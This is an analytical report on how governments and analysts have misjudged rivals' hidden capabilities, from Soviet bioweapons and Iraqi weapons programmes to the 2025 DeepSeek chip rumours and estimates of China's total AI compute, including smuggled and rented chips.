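The United States and its allies missed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its work on them. It hid much of this work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. One strong clue came in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. But the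 West had no idea how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Until then Western governments had done little more than ask questions.

The Soviets also misjudged the Americans. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists still cited fear of the United States catching up as a reason to put speed ahead of safety. This overestimate helped motivate the Soviet programme, which survived partly because the Americans underestimated it.

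Estimates of Iraq's hidden weapons programmes were famously too low at first and later too high, and the two errors are connected. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and reported no violations. Elsewhere, Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets. Few people were looking for this 1940s method because other countries had abandoned it as wasteful. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, but UN inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

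In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their evidence included Iraqi purchases of aluminium tubes, which turned out to be for rockets, and stories invented by an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball. Iraq's history of deceiving inspectors made the lack of better evidence look like more deception. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its own investigators found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, President Bush later called the decision to go to war on faulty intelligence the biggest regret of his presidency.

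Analysts in 2002 had correctly learned from 1991 that Iraq hid weapons programmes, but they seem to have learned much less from the successful inspections of the 1990s. Iraq may also have encouraged their error by staying deliberately vague about its weapons to frighten Iran.

### Why some programmes looked too big and others too small

The size of a programme's facilities explains part of the pattern, but large sites seem to help analysts only when they have a single plausible purpose. Bomber factories and missile sites are large and hard to mistake for anything else, so belief in the bomber and missile gaps lasted only the three or four years it took for cameras to reach the sites. Biopreparat's institutes were also large, but from outside they looked like part of a drug industry, and that error lasted some fifteen years. Alexander Bollfrass, a researcher who compared American, British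 and German intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, reports in Good Authority that analysts did worse on larger and more complex programmes, especially those that also produced electricity.

People inside a programme were very valuable sources, though mainly when they told the truth. Pasechnik revealed what satellites had not, while relying on Curveball was worse than having no informant at all. Information about leaders' intentions helped less than one might expect. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) examined American, British and West German intelligence assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. All three countries usually described current capabilities well, but collecting more information about intentions did not reliably improve their forecasts. Neither the Americans nor the British warned of India's 1974 nuclear test. They had assumed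 that India would not use material from foreign-supplied reactors in an explosive.

Inspections could improve estimates or mislead, depending on what inspectors were allowed to see. Bollfrass found that estimates were generally better where IAEA safeguards were stricter, because even routine checks make secret work harder. Yet Argentina built a secret uranium enrichment plant, and when an American attaché asked to see it, officials camouflaged everything for his visit. A former Argentine official said that the attaché left without talking to anyone and lost his post over it.

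Bollfrass found that estimates of import-heavy nuclear programmes were typically less accurate, even though foreign suppliers know what they sold, which should make such programmes easier to assess. British and American intelligence underestimated Pakistan's programme while watching A. Q. Khan, who bought much of its equipment. Counting purchases also gives analysts little idea of whether the buyer can use them. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, whose research Koch describes, argues that foreign help often held nuclear programmes back, and that Libya and Iraq received a lot of help and still failed. Both findings suggest treating a count of a rival's imported goods as evidence of what it could attempt, not of what it has achieved.

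Who wrote an estimate mainly affected whether it leaned high or low. In 1960 every agency's missile figures were too high, with Air Force intelligence the highest and the Army and Navy the closest. In 1964 the Air Force again gave the highest figure, 600 to 900 missiles by mid-1970, which was far too low but closer than the other agencies' figures. The Air Force had an interest in a large Soviet threat, and that interest made its error larger in 1960 and smaller in 1964. Bollfrass similarly found that analysts were more likely to overestimate a country they thought was in an arms race, although most of their errors had other causes.

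### Famous cases and base rates

Most of the cases above are famous because they ended badly or embarrassed somebody, whereas a correct forecast that a country would not build a bomb does not prompt an inquiry. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that criticism of the American agencies may generalise from a handful of cases, which is hard to check because the agencies do not systematically score their own estimates. A single miss is also weak evidence of bad judgment. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses it. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and the only way to tell is to look at many such judgments.

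A few researchers have checked large numbers of nuclear estimates for accuracy, with very different results. Montgomery examined American estimates of 16 countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and judged that the United States had overestimated nine of them. He also found that the estimates tended to follow existing policy, with warnings about North Korea becoming more severe as relations worsened. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early conference paper on the subject, calls the American record "uneven", with both overestimates and underestimates. Montgomery and Adam Mount later published a study of the same failures.

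*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2022) examines close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Almost 80% of those Miller could test were correct. The assessments were very poor in the late 1950s and good in the 1960s, which he attributes to the agencies learning from their early failures. Bollfrass calculates that British and American assessments were right well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

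Montgomery and Bollfrass cannot both be right about the typical error, but much of their disagreement probably comes from what they counted. Montgomery scored countries, so one long exaggeration about Libya counts as much as decades of sound reporting on another country. Bollfrass scored individual assessments, many of them cautious descriptions that were hard to get wrong. Scores can also change as new evidence appears. Koch's 2010 article treated the American claim that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium as doubtful, but that November North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

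Some forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more countries might get nuclear weapons within a decade, and the Pentagon named eight likely ones, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). Today nine countries have them, five more than in 1963. Exaggeration explains part of the gap between forecast and outcome, but the treaties and pressure that the warnings helped to bring about must explain part of it too. Similarly, US intelligence agencies thought in the late 1960s that the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 missile-defence launchers, and by 1974 treaties had limited the Soviets to 100.

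An intelligence agency can also have a high accuracy rate when many of its suspicions are false, because most countries are not hiding a weapons programme. Suppose 10 countries out of 100 are hiding one, and an agency correctly suspects 8 of them and wrongly suspects 9 of the other 90. It is right about 89 countries out of 100, which is close to Bollfrass's figure for the British and Americans. But 9 of its 17 suspicions are false, and it has missed 2 of the 10 real programmes. An official who hears that a particular rival is hiding something needs to know what share of such past suspicions were true, which overall accuracy does not show.

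## The DeepSeek R1 shock and the claims of hidden chips

In January 2025, American executives, investors and officials had a few days to decide whether the Chinese company DeepSeek was hiding tens of thousands of banned chips. The rumour that it had 50,000 Nvidia H100s is probably the best-known claim of hidden AI capability so far. It is also unusually easy to check, because DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to estimate how many chips it needed.

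DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek in 2023. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that High-Flyer had already bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, when those were the most advanced AI chips. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned that many.

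### Two models and one price

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model that scored close to the best American models of the previous summer. On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, which its engineers made by further training V3's base version to reason through problems step by step. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 was about level with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced only four months earlier. R1 scored 65.9% against o1's 63.4% on a set of coding problems, and 71.5% against 75.7% on graduate-level science questions.

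The famous $5.576 million price is for training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases it on 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. It calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips at about half the speed.

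DeepSeek's engineers stated plainly that the $6 million figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and test runs. It also left out salaries and the cost of owning the chips. *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from Dylan Patel's chip consultancy SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. It compared the $6 million figure to quoting one line of a parts list as the price of the whole product.

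The press then reported V3's price as R1's. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, although DeepSeek had not yet published any cost for R1. On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia lost about $600 billion that day, which was 17% of its market value according to *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment".

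### Why the same model set off two alarms

Some people concluded from R1 and its published figures that China needed very few chips, which would make American export controls pointless and American data centres a bad investment. Others concluded from the same evidence that China secretly had a great many.

They could disagree this much because a model's quality depends, roughly, on how much compute its developer used and how efficiently. Anyone could test R1, but nobody outside DeepSeek could observe either factor directly. R1's quality could mean that DeepSeek's methods were very good, or that it had used many more chips than it said. Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment bank Baird, took the second view. He told Fortune that he doubted DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s, and that he had little trust in what Chinese companies said.

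A single training run can therefore support the alarm about DeepSeek's efficiency or the alarm about its hidden chips, but not both. A planner who assumes the worst on both counts imagines DeepSeek using 50,000 H100s as efficiently as it used 2,048 H800s. That would allow training runs about 24 times as large as V3's, and the planner would have to explain why DeepSeek had released nothing to match. But the trade-off does not apply to the total number of chips a company owns. DeepSeek could have trained V3 very efficiently on 2,048 chips while using many thousands of others for experiments, serving customers or High-Flyer's share trading.

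DeepSeek's efficiency was also less extraordinary than it looked. Patel and colleagues estimate that ordinary progress in training methods cuts the compute needed about fourfold each year, and they cite Dario Amodei's higher estimate of tenfold. At those rates, a model that cost $30 million to train one year would cost $3 million to $7.5 million to train the next. CSIS thinks the surprise was that a Chinese company achieved the savings.

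DeepSeek might also have saved compute by distilling American models. OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing signs of this, and CSIS considers the evidence quite strong because early DeepSeek models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT. DeepSeek's engineers later gave an innocent explanation in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Nature version of the R1 paper. They wrote that V3's training data came from the web, where many pages contain text written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he could not be 100% sure whether DeepSeek had distilled other models. But he said other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without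 copied answers.

### How 50,000 Hopper chips became 50,000 H100s

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, made the claim about 50,000 H100s famous. He appeared on CNBC in the week DeepSeek released R1, a few days before the market fell. According to GoTranscript's transcript, he said, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". He added that DeepSeek could not talk about the chips because having them violated American export controls. He did not say how he knew. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview.

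Wang may have been repeating a different claim. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, guessed that the number came from a November 2024 post in which Patel said DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips includes the H100, but also the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed to be legal to sell in China. heise's *DeepSeek*, a German news story, likewise suggests that Wang's figure may be a misunderstanding. Neither Thompson nor heise had confirmation from Wang.

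Headlines soon dropped the distinction. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*, on the hardware site Wccftech, cited only Wang for the number. TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO* also reported that DeepSeek was training on H100s and H200s, although Wang had not mentioned the H200 in that interview. On 31 January, after the simpler version had been circulating for a week, Patel and colleagues published their full estimate and wrote that 50,000 Hopper chips were "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed".

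Heise lists the whole estimate, which comes to 60,000 chips because it includes 10,000 A100s from the generation before Hopper. CSIS's account of the export rules shows which of them DeepSeek could have bought lawfully:

| Chip | SemiAnalysis estimate | Lawful to buy in China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, in January 2025 |
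| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

On this estimate, DeepSeek would have needed smugglers or other illegal sellers for about 10,000 chips, a fifth of the number in Wang's claim. The total computing power is also much smaller than the count suggests. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's raw computing speed, so the 50,000 Hopper chips come to roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents. (For running a finished model the H20 does much better. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, from a Washington think tank, rates it 20% faster than the H100 at that job.)

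Even this estimate calls for caution. According to CSIS, it relies on anonymous industry sources. Patel and colleagues wrote that they "believe" DeepSeek has access to these chips, that it shares them with High-Flyer, and that it has "orders for" many more H20s, so some of the 30,000 may not have arrived yet. They were more confident in the less specific claim that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs* (2025) noted that smugglers had taken H100s into China, but found no evidence that DeepSeek had bought any from them.

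DeepSeek's service problems in early 2025 are weak evidence against a very large hidden stock of chips. The service had repeated outages and stopped accepting new users for a time. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a chip shortage is a far more likely cause.

### Does the training run need 50,000 chips?

Running around the clock, 2,048 chips provide 49,152 chip-hours a day, so 2.788 million chip-hours take about 57 days. This fits DeepSeek's statement that the main part of the training took less than two months. With 50,000 equally fast chips and no losses from connecting so many, the same work would take about 56 hours.

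This shows only that DeepSeek's figures agree with each other. A separate check is whether 2.8 million chip-hours could produce a model of V3's size at all. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token:

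6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Thompson gives the peak speed of 2,048 H800s as 3.97 × 10¹⁸ low-precision calculations a second. Over the 54 days of the main training phase, that adds up to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations. Training required only about 18% of that theoretical maximum, which is not demanding. Thompson also concluded that 2.8 million GPU hours was enough.

V3's design also suggests that DeepSeek trained it on H800s. The company's engineers worked hard to get around slow connections between chips, the H800's main weakness. Willison (2025) quotes Thompson's argument that these choices "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800", and that a company with H100s would probably have used a bigger cluster and skipped much of the work. CSIS calls this strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, but notes that the company could still own other chips. It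 would also have a reason to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of American law.

The figure of 50,000 chips seemed plausible partly because American companies used about that many. According to Sherwood News, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 49,152 H100s and used 39.3 million chip-hours, 14 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3. Anyone who assumed that a Chinese company would need about as much hardware as Meta would have expected a hidden cluster of about the size Wang described.

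Research before the final run also needs chips, but it does not obviously need 50,000 either. If DeepSeek's experiments used ten times as much compute as the final run, they would have taken 28 million chip-hours, which 10,000 H800s could supply in under four months. But at SemiAnalysis's average of about $27,000 per chip, including the server, buying just the 2,048 chips in the published cluster would cost around $55 million, ten times the rental figure in the headlines.

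The arithmetic thus removes the main reason for suspecting a hidden cluster, the belief that DeepSeek could not have trained V3 without one, but it does not rule one out. If DeepSeek did have 50,000 chips, the published training runs would have used less than 1% of the chips' annual capacity.

### What came out later

In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the export controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s (Reuters, carried by CTV News, September 2025). The statements conflict less than they seem to, because the officials were describing the chips DeepSeek had access to, while Nvidia was describing the chips DeepSeek had used. The officials may have had secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot check the claim, and "large volumes" could mean 2,000 chips or 50,000.

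In September 2025 Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, in which DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of the R1 stage. The engineers used 512 H800s for 198 hours to train an early version called R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Adding 5,000 chip-hours for preparing training data gives 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Several headlines again reported this as the cost of the whole model, but it is in addition to V3's $5.6 million, so the published total is about $5.9 million.

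This weakened an argument SemiAnalysis had made in January. Patel and colleagues had noticed that the first R1 paper omitted the compute used, and argued that DeepSeek left it out because the number would show it had more chips than people thought. The number turned out to be about 5% of V3's. They could still be right about the size of the fleet, since DeepSeek chose what to count, and its total leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Peer review gives only limited assurance here, because reviewers can ask for clarifications and judge whether a method should work, but they do not normally inspect a company's data centres.

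DeepSeek ran those preparatory experiments on A100s. Reuters reported this as the first time the company had acknowledged owning such chips. The disclosure was new in a DeepSeek paper, but the ownership had already been reported. Sherwood News had written in January that Liang said the company had 10,000 A100s, and McKenna had mentioned A100s as part of DeepSeek's own account. High-Flyer had bought them before the export controls began. Someone who read only the September headlines could easily have mistaken old, lawful purchases for a newly exposed secret.

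The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed DeepSeek received the H800 chips before the United States restricted them. Outside estimates of V3's full cost, including research, ranged from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

DeepSeek has since worked with Chinese chips too. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that it had done very little with Huawei's Ascend chips. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published an article on DeepSeek's support for them and on its V4.1 Flash model. A model that runs well on Huawei's chips may still have been trained on Nvidia's, so software support is weak evidence of which hardware DeepSeek trains on.

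The main claims now stand as follows:

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's efficient methods work | Confirmed | American researchers reproduced some of the results, according to CSIS |
| DeepSeek owns A100s | Confirmed | It reported using them in the R1 paper |
| V3's final run took 2.8 million H800-hours | Open, probably true | The arithmetic and the design fit, but only DeepSeek has the records |
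| DeepSeek developed R1 for $6 million in total | Unsupported | The figure covers V3's final run, and DeepSeek never made this claim |
| DeepSeek has about 50,000 Hopper chips | Open | The estimate relies on anonymous sources |
| DeepSeek obtained some H100s despite the ban | Open | US officials and SemiAnalysis say so, without public proof |
| DeepSeek has 50,000 H100s | Unsupported | Wang gave no source, and the likeliest origin is a count of several chip types |

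### What each camp asked for

People who believed that China needed few chips mostly attacked the export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fell, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less. CSIS answers that American companies were pursuing the same efficiencies without a chip shortage. Liang also seemed to see the shortage as a hindrance. He had said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

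People who wanted tighter controls could use either alarm. Amodei published an essay on 29 January, parts of which appear in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei had already argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. He now called them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". His argument had several steps:

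1. V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.
2. Companies spend what they save through efficiency on training better models, so having more chips still means having better AI.
3. AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
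4. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while.

None of these steps depends on DeepSeek hiding chips. Amodei mentioned the 50,000 figure, but more carefully than Wang. In a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, he wrote of "Hopper generation chips", added that "we can't be certain it is true", and guessed that they had cost about $1 billion. He thought the fleet included chips that were still legal, chips that had arrived before a ban and some that were probably smuggled, and he took this as a sign that the controls were working. A reader on LessWrong objected to the last step of his argument, writing that if such powerful models appeared in 2026 or 2027, China could steal them almost immediately. Another reader agreed but thought China might still lack the chips to run them at a competitive scale.

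Two think tanks drew narrower lessons. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls, and CSIS wanted Washington to stop large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei from becoming a real alternative to Nvidia. CSIS also traced much of the problem to American mistakes. Officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design new chips that met the October 2022 limits, but Nvidia slowed the connections on its existing A100s by blowing tiny fuses built into them, made some design changes to produce the H800, and kept selling. Officials understood the mistake by December 2022 but did not close the loophole until October 2023. IFP also attributed the legal chips behind DeepSeek's models to flaws in the controls, and warned that the H20 could be the next loophole.

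Industry leaders called for more energy and data centres. In the CNBC interview, Wang urged the government to "unleash U.S. energy" so that companies could run giant data centres. Scale AI had just bought a full-page newspaper advertisement declaring that America must win the "AI war". Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley's Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) reported that executives at Davos the week before the crash had pressed for more data centres and the right balance on regulation, even though Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, thought the United States was "probably a year-plus ahead". According to Nolan's *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (2025), Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American companies and welcomed cheaper AI.

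After the shock, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than the year before. DeepSeek cannot have caused all of that increase, because CNBC's host discussed Microsoft's $80 billion in the interview with Wang before the market reacted to R1.

A year later, Amodei was still citing DeepSeek in the argument over chip sales, but as evidence of a chip shortage. IBTimes UK reported in January 2026 that he opposed new sales of Nvidia chips to China, arguing that companies like DeepSeek had themselves said they were falling behind because they didn't have enough chips.

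## How much computing power China could hide

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to check whether the company needed a hidden stock of chips. A secret state programme would publish nothing, so analysts have to estimate how many chips China could have obtained and how many of those could be training a model that nobody abroad has seen. On current estimates, China has enough chips for at least one large secret training run, but it can't plausibly be hiding nearly as many chips as America has.

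### Where the chips come from

Chinese companies import chips legally, buy Chinese ones, buy smuggled ones and rent chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated how much each source had supplied by about the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
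| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about the legal imports, because the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal most of what China bought. Almost half of the legal total consists of 1.5 million H20s, each with about 15% of an H100's computing power. Huawei made over three quarters of the Chinese chips by computing power. Company reports make the figures for Chinese chips fairly reliable, but independent testers have not established how well the chips perform.

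To have secretly made far more AI chips, Huawei would have needed a large secret stock of memory, much of it foreign. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* suggests that factory capacity would not have stopped it. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, had an estimated capacity of 45,000 advanced silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, and if it used all of them for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor pieces a year. But AI chips also need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of very fast memory mounted next to the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even after counting foreign stockpiles, slower substitutes and smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates about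 4% for 2026, on the deliberately aggressive assumption that Huawei makes two million AI chips that year.

### How Epoch AI counted the smuggled chips

There are no public records of chip smuggling, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates both how many smuggled chips leave legitimate supply chains and how many arrive in China. In theory the two numbers should match.

For the first count, Epoch collected the cases that prosecutors and journalists described in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90%. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.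 Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and in the Supermicro indictment prosecutors specifically claim that only $510 million worth reached China.

Epoch discounted the total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect about 25% of diverted compute (range 10% to 80%), partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This produced a median of 530,000.

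The second count multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, so Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumed most sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each. It allowed for higher sales in the months of 2025 when the United States blocked the H20, and added an allowance for buyers who smuggle without a dealer. The median was 700,000, with a 90% range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

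Epoch then combined the two, giving more weight to the first, and got a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China bought legally or made itself roughly 1.2 million chips, so the median is about a third of its total, excluding rented chips. Including rented chips, using Zakaria's figure, lowers the smuggled share to a little over a fifth.

Blending the two estimates makes the upper end look more certain than it is. Epoch averaged random draws from them, which it acknowledges narrows the range. Averaging makes sense if both methods are sound and their errors are independent. If one method is wrong, the true figure could be anywhere in the other's range, including 2.3 million, the top of the dealer count. A planner looking for an upper bound should probably keep that number in mind.

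Epoch's median is higher than Zakaria's 452,000 mainly because Epoch assumes smugglers moved newer, more powerful chips. Their counts of physical chips are closer, at 466,000 and 378,000. New evidence can change these estimates a lot. Zakaria's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

### Renting is less secret than it looks

Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they used remotely in Southeast Asia. Zakaria thinks that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. Carnegie's account seems more plausible, because the delay between chips matters most in training, and chips in a single Malaysian building are close together wherever the engineers are.

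King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the low end is more likely. To get the high end, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips and the compute that leading American AI companies use. The remaining 9 million is all that was left for anyone to rent, so China would reach the high end only by renting all of it.

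Renting chips has a serious drawback for a secret programme, because the data centre's owner knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and could cut them off. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries to American ones because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. So far, though, King knows of no cloud provider that shares data on its Chinese customers' usage with the US government. Rented compute is currently hidden from Washington mostly because no one is required to report it.

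### The upper bound

Zakaria's upper figure of 4.8 million is the sum of the tops of his four ranges. If the four errors are independent, a rough calculation puts the equivalent limit at about 4 million.

Adding the worst-case estimates together still gives a useful upper limit. With Epoch's figure of 1.6 million for smuggling, China could have had at most about 3.3 million H100-equivalents on its own soil by the end of 2025. Adding Zakaria's highest figure for rented chips raises the total to 5.1 million. Using King's 9 million instead would raise it to over 12 million, but only if Chinese companies had rented every available chip in the world.

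The worldwide count of AI chips gives another limit on what China could hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, starts from Epoch's data on about 20 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster anywhere.

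In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated the total from how much compute Chinese AI services need. He thinks answering users takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so China would need 431,000 of them. Adding 128,000 for training gives a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, while the others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. This gave him a total of 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's estimate.

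Corvino and Zakaria had not shared their numbers beforehand, and they found the match encouraging. It is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Corvino's result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Using 10% would have given him 5.6 million, and 30% only 1.9 million. His method also seems to count some idle time twice. If 20% of the fleet is working at a given moment, the total should be the compute actually running divided by 20%. That compute is 237,000 for users plus an average of about 34,000 for training, which gives a total of roughly 1.4 million. Corvino also describes his total as chips that China has purchased, while over a third of Zakaria's total is rented.

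A demand-side count is also a poor way to find a secret programme, because it starts from the uses people know about. Corvino estimated that government surveillance, military-related uses and industrial systems together account for 45,000 H100-equivalents, and said he was least confident in this number. His count does establish that known Chinese AI services need far fewer chips than China has. Some of the remaining chips could be training something secret, although many are probably old, weak or still in boxes.

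### The "dark compute" headline

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported a much more alarming figure, a national total of 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power announced by China's industry ministry (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ calculations a second). The article, republished by The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), said this was over 6,000 times China's total on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and that some experts thought it could point to a "dark pool" of compute.

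The headline wrongly treats the Top500 as an estimate of China's AI compute. The Top500 ranks individual supercomputers on a test of high-precision arithmetic, the kind scientists use in simulations, and most commercial AI data centres never appear on it. The ministry counted the simpler calculations that AI uses, which chips perform much faster. According to the article itself, the two figures are not directly comparable, and 1,882 exaflops would shrink to between 120 and 230 on the Top500's standard. That already reduces the ratio from 6,000 to roughly 400 to 700.

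Most of the remaining gap comes from comparing a whole country with a short list of machines. American cloud companies hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, or around 16,000 exaflops of AI computing. That is almost 9,000 times the 1.8 exaflops of El Capitan, the American machine that then led the Top500, but the ratio is not evidence that Amazon and Microsoft are hiding their data centres.

The ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops is easier to compare with outside estimates when converted into chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that an earlier official total, 788 exaflops for June 2025, was based on 16-bit calculations, a common format for AI training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ of these a second, so if the ministry still counts the same way, its figure is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria's figures for the legal, domestic and smuggled chips inside China add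 up to 1.8 million. So the supposedly dark compute was about what outsiders had already estimated, and the Chinese government had announced it. National totals had also been published before. CSET's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, a translation of an older paper from a Chinese state think tank, gives 135 exaflops, based on a count of servers across the country.

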